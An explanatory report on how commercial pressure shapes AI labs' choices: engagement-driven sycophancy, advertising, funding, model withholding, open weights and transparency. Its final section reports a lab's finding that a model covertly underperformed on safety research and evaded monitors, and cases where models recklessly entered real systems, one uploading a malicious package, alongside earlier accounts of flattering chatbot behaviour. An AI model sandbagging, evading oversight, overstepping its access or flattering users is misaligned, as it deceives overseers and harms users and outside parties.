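The company did not mention revenue in its explanation. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) makes the link to its business, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times. Four of them said this version had stood out from the other candidates because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI had been tracking return visits since early 2023, under Nick Turley, whom it had hired to help develop money-making products. The company says it looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful.

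Most of ChatGPT's users don't pay, but a large and active audience helps OpenAI sell subscriptions and attract investors. OpenAI has admitted that it gave users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts. The claim that it did so for commercial reasons rests on employees' accounts, though these fit OpenAI's statement that its trials measure usage as well as ratings.

OpenAI also had reason to doubt that more use meant more benefit. In late 2024, it worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use caused those outcomes.

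Customers reacted quickly against the most obvious flattery, but subtler flattery lasted longer. OpenAI went back to its March version, which Altman also considered too sycophantic, to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These cases don't prove that ChatGPT caused the crises, but they fit Trout's argument that customers put little pressure on a company when they are slow to recognise a harm.

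In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating. Outside researchers found it better at handling signs of mental illness, but some users thought it was cold. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, according to four employees who had access to the company's messages. That month Altman also said that OpenAI had dealt with the serious mental health problems, so ChatGPT could be friendlier again. The commercial pressure came after OpenAI had released the safer model, when managers concluded that the change was driving users away.

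### Code red, advertising and revenue

In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo after Google's new Gemini model overtook OpenAI's on standard tests. He postponed work on advertising, health and shopping agents, and a personal assistant so that staff could make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, according to Mediafax's *ChatGPT în Criză*. Delaying advertising meant giving up short-term income, so the memo is better evidence of rivalry than of pressure for immediate revenue. The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman also wanted "better use of user signals", the kind of feedback that led to the flattering update. OpenAI had by then promised to add tests for sycophancy, which made a repeat less likely.

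The need for money more clearly changed OpenAI's position on advertising. In 2024, Altman called combining ads with AI "uniquely unsettling" and described ads as a "last resort", according to Digiday's *From hatred to hiring*. By December, the company had annualised revenue of about $4 billion and expected to use up $5 billion in cash a year. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said it had no active plans for advertising but was open to new sources of revenue. In internal forecasts leaked in April 2025, OpenAI expected income from free users to be $1 billion in 2026 and $25 billion by 2029.

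OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By December, ad revenue was running at $3 billion a year, according to UDN's *OpenAI：上市前拚衝高營收*. Friar warned against making too much of that figure, which assumes every day is like Cyber Monday, one of the busiest days for online shopping.

A company that sells advertising in its chatbot has a reason to prolong conversations and steer answers in advertisers' favor, though advertising doesn't by itself make a chatbot unsafe. Altman said in 2025 that altering ChatGPT's answers for money would be a "trust-destroying moment", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads*. OpenAI has promised to keep ads separate from answers.

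The Decoder also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had begun to prioritize engagement metrics when refining its models, even before the ads arrived. Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher who resigned as the ad tests began, expected the first ads to follow the company's rules but feared that later ones would not, because growing revenue would create pressure to override the rules. Confirming this prediction would require evidence that the models' answers had changed.

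On December 3, 2026, Brockman told staff that revenue would replace weekly users as OpenAI's main measure of success. He called "time-discounted revenue", which counts expected future income but gives it less weight than current income, the company's "north star", according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. ITHome's *OpenAI 布罗克曼内部发话：公司上市前要“向钱看”* reports that OpenAI was about 20% short of its revenue target for the quarter and expected to use up roughly $45 billion in cash during 2026.

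The memo is direct evidence of what OpenAI's leaders want staff to pursue, but it could improve or worsen safety. A measure that includes future revenue gives the company a reason to avoid accidents that would drive customers away. It also weakens the incentive to please free users just to keep them coming back, although advertising restores some of that incentive. But revenue leaves out harm to people who aren't customers, the externality at the centre of the theory. Brockman told staff to resist commercial pressures "which get in the way of the mission", but left them to judge which pressures those were. He also promised to make safety and security part of everything the company did.

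### Money from the Gulf

Anthropic has also changed its position on Gulf investment to raise money. In 2024 it ruled out investment from Saudi Arabia on national security grounds. In July 2025, Wired published an internal message in which Dario Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from Gulf states. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators and said he was not thrilled about it. But he estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and wrote that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without this money. He also wrote that it was difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in the company that September.

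This is the clearest documented case of a lab giving up a principle because it needed capital, since Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, explained his reasons to staff in writing. The decision affected who could profit from Anthropic, not how it tested its models. Amodei wanted investors to have no control over the company, but he recognised that the hope of further investment could give them some influence. OpenAI's investors used the same kind of power when they made their money conditional on a new structure.

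### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

Seven months later, Anthropic refused a demand from one of its most important customers, the US Department of War (formerly the Defense Department). Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the department already used Claude widely for work such as intelligence analysis. The department wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

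The department threatened to stop using Claude, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and invoke emergency powers to force it to remove the safeguards. Amodei still refused. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the department applied the label.

Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from defence work were at risk. The loss across the whole business could reach "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Anthropic was asking the court to block the government's action, so its executives had a reason to emphasise the damage.

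Anthropic's sales kept growing despite the dispute, though they might have grown faster without it. Annualised revenue reached $65 billion by the end of July, seven times the figure a year earlier, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Frier Tells Employees Not To Worry About Anthropic's IPO*. The dispute is still in the courts. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the supply-chain label in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Nolan.

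The refusal also had commercial benefits. It supported Anthropic's reputation as the careful lab, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store within days. It may also have helped the company keep staff who would have objected to the government's terms. But Anthropic could not count on these benefits when it refused, and the government had already spelled out its threats, so accepting the terms looked like the safer commercial choice. The refusal is therefore strong evidence that a lab will sometimes risk revenue for a principle, though the principle here concerned how a customer could use an existing product, not whether to delay a dangerous one.

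The legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg think corporate structure helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic approach defence work differently. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), they argue that OpenAI can present a defence contract as a source of income for its foundation's charitable work, while Anthropic has to justify one directly by its mission of safe AI.

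The explanation is plausible but hard to test by comparing two companies whose leaders also hold different views. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's appointees did not yet have a majority on Anthropic's board when Amodei refused. Eldar and Ørberg also point to OpenAI's planned stock-market listing as a source of pressure for profit, but Anthropic was preparing for its own listing and went public first.

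### Models held back

Anthropic also gave up sales when it held back Mythos. OpenAI did too when it slowed the release of Astra, whose hacking abilities had reached a threshold OpenAI calls critical.

Both companies also had business reasons to wait, since a model that helped criminals break into customers' systems would have hurt its developer. Friar said in December that OpenAI must be able to promise customers, regulators and governments that it will hold back a model that isn't ready. Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Mythos so they could find weaknesses in their own software, which protected the public and strengthened Anthropic's ties with large customers. A lab short of computing power may also lose less from a delay, because it could not have served all the demand at once.

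A lab could have these reasons and still be sincere about the delays. But market pressure works best on visible dangers to paying customers, and hacking is one of them, so the delays are weaker evidence of what a lab would do about other dangers.

OpenAI's restraint over Astra also had limits. It began training a significantly more powerful model on August 28, according to Nolan, in the same month it slowed Astra's release. A company that holds back a finished model loses some sales, but it can use the time to work on the next one.

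## Why do companies release some models openly and keep others closed?

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives away something it could have sold. Companies that do this usually say they want to spread the benefits of AI, while companies that keep their models closed often cite safety. Both groups also have commercial reasons, and when a company has switched from one approach to the other, competition usually explains the timing better than safety does.

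### How a closed model earns money

A developer pays for training once, then charges customers for each use, usually by the token (a short piece of text). Only the developer and the partners it licenses can run a closed model, so the developer controls the price. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4, which customers could buy through Anthropic, Amazon or Google at the same price. By contrast, 16 companies competed to run DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for customers.

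Keeping a model closed also protects trade secrets, because rivals can't examine its weights or design. The protection is incomplete, because a developer with an account on the model's service can still use distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worry that imitations will undercut them on price, and in 2026 they began sharing information to detect such copying, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. They can at least block accounts they suspect, which a developer can't do for a model whose weights it has published.

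### How giving a model away can pay

A free model can hurt rivals that depend on selling theirs. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, and Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a 2024 letter that releasing Llama openly did not undercut Meta's revenue the way it would for companies that sell access to models. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed technology.

Outsiders may also improve an open model or build products around it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that developers had published more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. It describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements that attract more users.

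Openness helps with hiring too, since many researchers want others to see and use their work. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave this as a reason for publishing models. He also argued that secrecy gives a company only a temporary advantage when technology changes this fast.

Other companies profit from open models no matter who trains them. Nvidia sells chips that run them, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on. Both have hosted an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which argues that open weights let start-ups and universities use advanced AI without paying the prices of frontier models. That may well be true, but those users would still need chips or cloud services. Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it can profit from closed models too.

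The US government's risk review of advanced models excludes open-weight ones, and Tech Policy Press attributes this partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and a start-up lobby. The exclusion gives developers another commercial reason to publish weights, because a review can delay a launch.

### OpenAI closed its models, then opened two

OpenAI said at its founding in 2015 that it would encourage its researchers to publish code and would share any patents. It released its first language model, GPT-1, in full, but in 2019 it released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a smaller version, because it feared that people would use the model for influence campaigns and other harm. It kept the weights of GPT-3 and its successors closed (Björkegren, 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*).

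The safety argument for secrecy predates OpenAI's products. In a January 2016 email that OpenAI later published, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that the organisation should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI's early openness therefore had a competitive purpose.

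By 2020 OpenAI also had a commercial reason for secrecy. When it began selling access to GPT-3, the first reason it gave for not publishing the weights was that sales would help pay for its research. It also said it could respond to misuse more easily if it ran the model itself. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding details of the model's design. Either motive could have led OpenAI to close its models, so the decision doesn't show which mattered more.

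OpenAI's return to open weights is more informative, because competition was a reason to release weights and caution was a reason not to. DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable open-weight model, on January 20, 2025. Eleven days later, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source and needed a different strategy. On August 5, OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. *American AI Companies Open Up To Counter China* (Yang, 2025) presents the release as a response to Chinese competition.

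Altman postponed the release of gpt-oss in July to allow more safety tests. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models on a test of practical biology knowledge. Other leading open models did about as well. The testers concluded that the release could add some new biological capability, and OpenAI went ahead with it. Two days later, OpenAI launched a stronger model, GPT-5, and kept it closed.

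### Meta has reversed twice

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers and officials. Someone leaked them a week later. Meta at first tried to have the copies taken down, but in July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download.

Llama 4 disappointed many users in 2025. That June, Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and began recruiting researchers with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Life After Llama*. In July, Zuckerberg cited safety in writing that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark, the first model from its rebuilt lab, as a closed product.

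Meta changed course again four months later, on August 10, when it published the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to do the same for Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. It released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 on October 15 under the name Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes "limited commercial terms" that let many, but not all, developers use the model for free.

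Zuckerberg said Meta was releasing models openly because a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. He also wanted American open models to be the best in the world. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggests more commercial motives. Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and the company needed to regain momentum and reassure investors. The Chinese company Moonshot had also just released Kimi K3, which the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* called the world's leading open-weight model.

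Safety is a weak explanation for this sequence. If Muse Spark was too dangerous to publish in April, a later version would normally need more caution. Meta says it gave the open version additional safety training and that the model met the thresholds in its safety framework. Zuckerberg also promised that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). These steps could explain why Meta thought the release was acceptable, but not why it wanted to release the model.

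Zuckerberg would reply that openness is itself a safety measure, because the greatest danger is one organisation having too much control. Platformer objected that this redefines AI safety as a question of who holds power and neglects whether anyone can control the systems. Zuckerberg's argument also suits Meta, which earns its money from advertising and trails the leading sellers of closed models.

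### Mistral and the Chinese developers

Mistral, a French company with no advertising business, uses open models to win users and has sold closed ones to earn revenue. It published its first model in September 2023 under a licence with almost no conditions. Five months later it launched a stronger one, Mistral Large, as a closed product, alongside a partnership with Microsoft. It released the weights of the next version for research but charged for commercial use. In December 2025 it published Mistral Large 3, again under a permissive licence. By then Chinese companies were giving away very capable models, so customers had less reason to pay for a closed model from a smaller lab. This explanation is an inference from the timing, but safety concerns would not explain why Mistral closed one version and opened a later, stronger one.

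Alibaba has also mixed the two approaches, publishing most Qwen models but keeping Qwen3-Max, its largest model of September 2025, closed. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it can profit when a customer runs a free Qwen model on its machines. DeepSeek was backed by a hedge fund and could publish its models without needing to recover their cost right away.

These companies also benefit from national policy. In a November report from their investigation of American companies' use of Chinese models, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party note that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also write that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing.

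The chairs conclude that China is deliberately trying to make other countries dependent on its models. The State Council's instruction is good evidence of what the government wants, but weaker evidence of why each company releases its models openly, since a company trying to catch up would have reason to do so even without government encouragement.

According to the committees, new licences from some Chinese developers require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports, citing CNBC, that China's government is also considering limits on overseas access to the country's leading models. A company can therefore release open models to win customers and restrict later models once those customers depend on it, although they can keep using the versions they have already downloaded.

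### How far behind are open models, and how much cheaper?

Nagle and Yue studied prices and use from May to September 2025 on OpenRouter, a service through which customers can send requests to many models. Customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, or 87% less. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), who also used data from Microsoft's cloud service, found that open models cost 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence.

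Nagle and Yue measured the capability gap by taking the best closed model each week and counting the weeks until an open model matched its score. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the average wait fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks in the first half of 2025.

Other estimates of the lag are longer. The research group Epoch AI has put it at six months to a year for open models, according to Zhang. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models, most of which are open, had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, as Mahmood (2026) told Congress. These estimates depend on the test used, and a model trained on a stronger model's answers may match the stronger model's scores but do worse on unfamiliar work.

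In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Z.ai could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The House Homeland Security Committee takes this as proof that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. A five-month gap is only slightly shorter than six, but it gives defenders little time to prepare.

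### Why did customers keep paying more?

Despite the price difference, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens in Nagle and Yue's data and earned 96% of the revenue. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for example, was used far more than an open Qwen model, even though it cost more ($2.00 versus $0.18 per million tokens) and scored lower on GPQA (67% versus 75%). Among models with similar prices and scores, open ones were used 63% to 88% less than closed ones.

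Nagle and Yue then estimated that if every customer in that position had switched to the better, cheaper open model, customers across the whole market would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025, or about 70% of what they spent. Closed developers would have lost at least that much revenue.

The estimate is rough because OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market and the calculation ignores the cost of switching. It also compares models only on price and test scores, so any extra that customers pay for reliability or security counts as waste. Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that Nagle accepts some of these reasons as valid. Nagle is also chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

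Customers have since moved towards open models. Tunguz, an investor, found that open models had reached 69% of token use on OpenRouter by June 2026. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports from the House investigation that open models received 60% of the tokens sent from the United States in August, and that most of those tokens went to Chinese models. OpenRouter attracts people who like to switch between models, which probably raises the open share, but its records leave out anyone who runs an open model on their own machines, which lowers it.

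At average 2025 prices, open models would receive only about 16% of the spending even if they accounted for 60% of the tokens.

### American companies on Chinese models

The three companies that the House committees examined in detail all said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, though the average difference is smaller.

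Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American computers for customer support. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts each day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer for its models. Anysphere built the coding model in its product, Cursor, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. SpaceX bought Anysphere in August 2026, and Anysphere has told the committees it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

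The three cases show why companies adopt these models, but not how many do. The committees call their examples "illustrative, not exhaustive". Airbnb has said that its AI work runs overwhelmingly on American models, but the companies knew that Congress disapproved, so they had reason to understate their dependence on these models.

Airbnb's arrangement also shows the weakness of open models as a business. Alibaba's model supports a large American company, but Alibaba earns nothing from it directly because another company provides the computers that run it.

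### What cheap models do to safety budgets

Closed developers pay for safety research and for training new models partly out of their margin, the difference between what customers pay and what it costs to serve them. Free open models threaten that margin, but in mid-2026 Anthropic's models still brought in far more than they cost to run. One reason may be that open and closed models serve different customers. Interconnects, an AI researcher's newsletter, argues that closed labs earn their money from the most demanding knowledge work, while the market for open models will take longer to grow.

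Evidence from financial markets is ambiguous. Investors sold Nvidia's shares heavily a week after DeepSeek released R1. Björkegren looked for a broader pattern across 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon did worse around open releases than around closed ones. But many of these differences were not statistically significant, and for Google and Amazon they disappeared when the later releases were included.

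The clearer result concerned government bonds. Björkegren tracked the yield on 30-year US bonds, the annual return that investors demand for lending to the government, from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. Compared with the trend, yields fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. The models' test scores, their distance from the frontier and the nationality of the open developers did not explain the difference.

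In theory, long-term interest rates rise when people expect much faster growth or a catastrophe, because saving for the future then seems less worthwhile. Investors may therefore think open models make one of those outcomes more likely. They may also expect many more companies to borrow to build on open models. The study can't separate these explanations, and with only 47 releases, other news could have caused some of the movement, so the study is not evidence that investors think open models are dangerous.

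The shrinking lead could affect safety more directly than prices do. If an open model will match a closed one 13 weeks after the closed model's release, delaying that release by a month for more testing could use up a third of the time in which the closed developer has the better product, compared with only a sixth if the lead is 27 weeks. This assumes that open developers advance at their own pace. If they catch up mainly by copying the answers of released models, they can't start until the closed model is out, so a delay shortens the lead much less.

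Open models can also weaken closed developers' safety promises. A strong open-weight model could trigger the competitor clauses in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks, and it would keep triggering them because its developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

Wide use of an open model doesn't pay for its testing. Meta can draw on advertising and Alibaba on its other businesses, so a bad quarter of model sales hurts them less, but their safety work depends on what the rest of the company, or the state, is willing to spend. A developer without such support has to charge for something, which is one reason for Mistral's closed models and perhaps for the new Chinese licences.

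The House committees recommend that the US government fill part of this gap with a national programme that would give American developers of open models public computing power and shared testing facilities. The programme could pay for safety work that customers don't fund. But its main purpose would be to compete with China, so it would also face pressure to release models quickly.

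## Do open developers disclose more than closed ones?

A model's published weights reveal its size and design, but not its training data, how much computing power the developer used, which dangers the developer tested for or who has misused the model since. A developer that releases the weights can still keep all of this secret, and a closed developer can disclose much of it.

Open developers disclose more on average, but two unusually candid companies account for the difference. On safety, the best-known open developers disclose much less than their main closed rivals.

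### How the transparency index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they had made public about their flagship models. Each company received one point for every yes on 100 yes-or-no questions. Thirty-four questions are about what went into the model, such as data, computing power, energy and money. Thirty are about the model itself, including its design, abilities, risks and safeguards. The remaining 36 are about what happens after release, such as how people use the model and how the company deals with misuse.

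Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Seven companies wrote their own reports. The researchers, helped by an AI agent, searched for public information about the other six. All 13 could then contest their scores, and this stage raised the average by almost ten points.

A point for disclosing water use counts as much as a point for publishing risk tests, so a high total doesn't mean a company is open about safety. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the rest, partly because they could add facts that outsiders could not have found. The Stanford institute that runs the index has partnerships with Google and IBM, the top scorer, but the researchers say these did not affect the results.

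The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The 2025 edition was still the latest in mid-October 2026, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 exaggerates the change. The researchers made many questions stricter, left only nine questions unchanged, and added four companies that all scored in the bottom half. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell only from about 55 to 49.

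Some companies, however, became more secretive. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer of open models, stopped publishing how much data and computing power it used. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The share of companies that agreed to write a report when researchers contacted them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

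### Five open developers and eight closed ones

The five companies with open flagship models averaged 50 points, compared with 35 for the eight with closed ones. The open group led on all three sets of questions, most clearly on what went into the model. But the median score was lower for open developers (32) than for closed ones (37).

The averages and medians lead to different conclusions because the open developers' scores are split. IBM scored 95 and AI21 Labs 66, but DeepSeek scored 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26. Closed developers' scores varied almost as much. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72, followed by Anthropic (46), Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35), Mistral (18), and xAI and the image company Midjourney (14 each). Mistral counts as closed here because its flagship model was closed at the time.

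The table shows the average share of points that companies earned on seven topics. Its last two columns compare the best-known open developers with three of their main closed rivals.

| Topic | All five open | All eight closed | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of training data | 52% | 18% | 22% | 22% |
| Computing power | 40% | 17% | 26% | 4% |
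| Design of the model | 80% | 13% | 75% | 8% |
| Risks | 40% | 28% | 13% | 47% |
| Safeguards in the model | 32% | 40% | 7% | 67% |
| How people use it | 20% | 28% | 0% | 27% |
| Monitoring after release | 40% | 45% | 10% | 57% |
| Overall score out of 100 | 50 | 35 | 30 | 41 |

The last two columns are more relevant to frontier AI. IBM estimated that its model cost about $10 million to build, whereas frontier models cost billions, so IBM has less to lose by revealing how its model works. The overall comparison depends on which closed companies are included, since adding xAI would lower their average from 41 to 34. The well-known open developers disclose far more than the closed companies about the design of their models and the computing power behind them, but much less about risks and safeguards. The two groups are equally secretive about the sources of their training data.

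Open developers can't monitor copies of their models that run on other people's machines, which excuses some of these gaps. But DeepSeek and Alibaba also run their own services and could have published data on those. A company that releases its weights can also test the model for dangers beforehand and publish the results.

A newer ranking gave a similar result. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked Mistral and three Chinese developers of open models in the bottom half of nine companies, according to *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns* in The Straits Times. Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey, and neither did xAI. Mistral, which came last, said the institute's framework did not suit its approach to developing models.

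### Does openness cause disclosure?

A company that publishes a model's weights has to reveal the model's size and much of its design, because nobody could run it otherwise. That explains most of the gap between open and closed developers on design disclosure, and one of the index's questions is whether the weights are public.

The rest of the correlation is weak evidence. Five companies picked at random from these 13 would outscore the other eight by at least as much about 15% of the time, so the gap could be chance. It could also come from differences in who the companies sell to. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, and Writer came second with a closed model. Businesses that build products on a model take on some of its risks, so they have reason to ask about its data and tests. But Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses, and it scored only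 39.

Following the same company over time would be a better test, but the two clearest cases conflict. Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18 when it replaced an open flagship with a closed one, and it lost every point it had earned for describing data and computing power. That fits the idea that openness encourages disclosure. But Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 while its flagship was still open. Both companies have since changed their approach again, so a later edition of the index could provide more evidence.

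### What closed developers keep secret

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, computing power, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later.

Companies have also become more guarded about publishing research. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI and others built on it. By April 2025, Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, according to the Financial Times. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that the company was also reluctant to publish results that made its Gemini models look worse than rivals'.

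Companies gave Wan and colleagues different reasons for withholding information. For 27 of the 100 questions, Anthropic said it was doing so "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property," and did not cite safety. Google gave more specific reasons. It wrote that disclosing details of its training data could help someone poison the data, and that disclosing figures on computing power could reveal trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. On environmental effects, it pointed to the lack of a standard way to measure them.

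Neither company mentioned lawsuits, but Wan and colleagues think the risk of being sued discourages developers from disclosing information about their data. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and a detailed list of data sources could help other authors sue.

### Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

An outsider can start by asking how a criminal would use the information. Instructions for getting around a model's safeguards are plainly dangerous. The total cost of training a model, or the electricity it used, would give little help to an attacker. Yet only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models cost, and ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about energy, carbon or water.

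Most of the companies that promised the White House they would protect their model weights from theft at first published nothing about how they did so, and security seemed a good reason not to. A year later, eight of the 13 companies in the index, including Anthropic and Google, had described their protections, so at least a general description must have been safe to publish. IBM's near-perfect score is weaker evidence that disclosure is safe, because the details of a small model are less useful to both attackers and competitors.

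A company's willingness to show the information in confidence to a regulator or an auditor is another clue to its motive. Fear of misuse is a reason to keep training details off the internet, but not to keep them from someone who will protect them. A company that still refuses probably has another motive, though agreeing doesn't rule one out.

Delays are harder to interpret. DeepMind's embargo fits a commercial motive better than a safety one, because a competitive advantage may have largely disappeared after six months, while a dangerous method would still be dangerous. But delays can also serve safety, as when security researchers postpone publication to give companies time to fix a flaw.

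The companies' selective disclosure also suggests self-interest. Twelve of the 13 published tests of their models' abilities, but only four published risk tests when they released their models. Good results on ability tests attract customers, while evidence of risks can help someone who sues the company.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a company is withholding information for profit or for safety, because the same information can matter to both. A training method that would help a rival catch up would also help a careless rival build something dangerous. A company that keeps the method secret to protect its profits may still make the world safer. Outsiders can usually judge whether a safety reason is plausible more easily than whether it is the company's real reason.

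### Models used inside the company

Outsiders often cannot examine a developer's most capable model. Frontier companies use their newest models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Staff may also use versions of a public model that have greater abilities or weaker safety filters than the released version.

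This matters because a model can do harm before its release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, and because companies use their best models to help build the next ones.

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that companies report what an internal model can do, how staff use it, what safeguards apply and who oversees it. They weigh the risks of disclosing each kind of information, and intend their list for private reports to regulators as well as public system cards.

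Open developers do not inherently disclose more about their unreleased models than closed developers do. Outsiders learn nothing from the weights of one model about the next one, which the company may already be using and may decide to keep closed.

### Disclosures against a company's interest

Closed developers have also published findings that make them look bad. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research and hid this. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when it was presented as making AI more capable. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company could not find the exact cause. OpenAI had already disclosed in September that models of this class could evade its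 monitoring of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions.

The November report is strong evidence that commercial pressure doesn't always stop companies from disclosing bad news. It gave customers and regulators a reason to doubt OpenAI's leading model and its monitoring. Outsiders would have struggled to discover the problem, so OpenAI could probably have chosen not to disclose it.

Anthropic had less choice about disclosing its models' break-ins. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. The instructions described the tests as simulations, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

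Anthropic's disclosure is weaker evidence of candour than OpenAI's, because the victims might have revealed these break-ins anyway. Its assessment of the models' behaviour is stronger evidence, because it could have blamed the configuration error alone. Instead, it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done.

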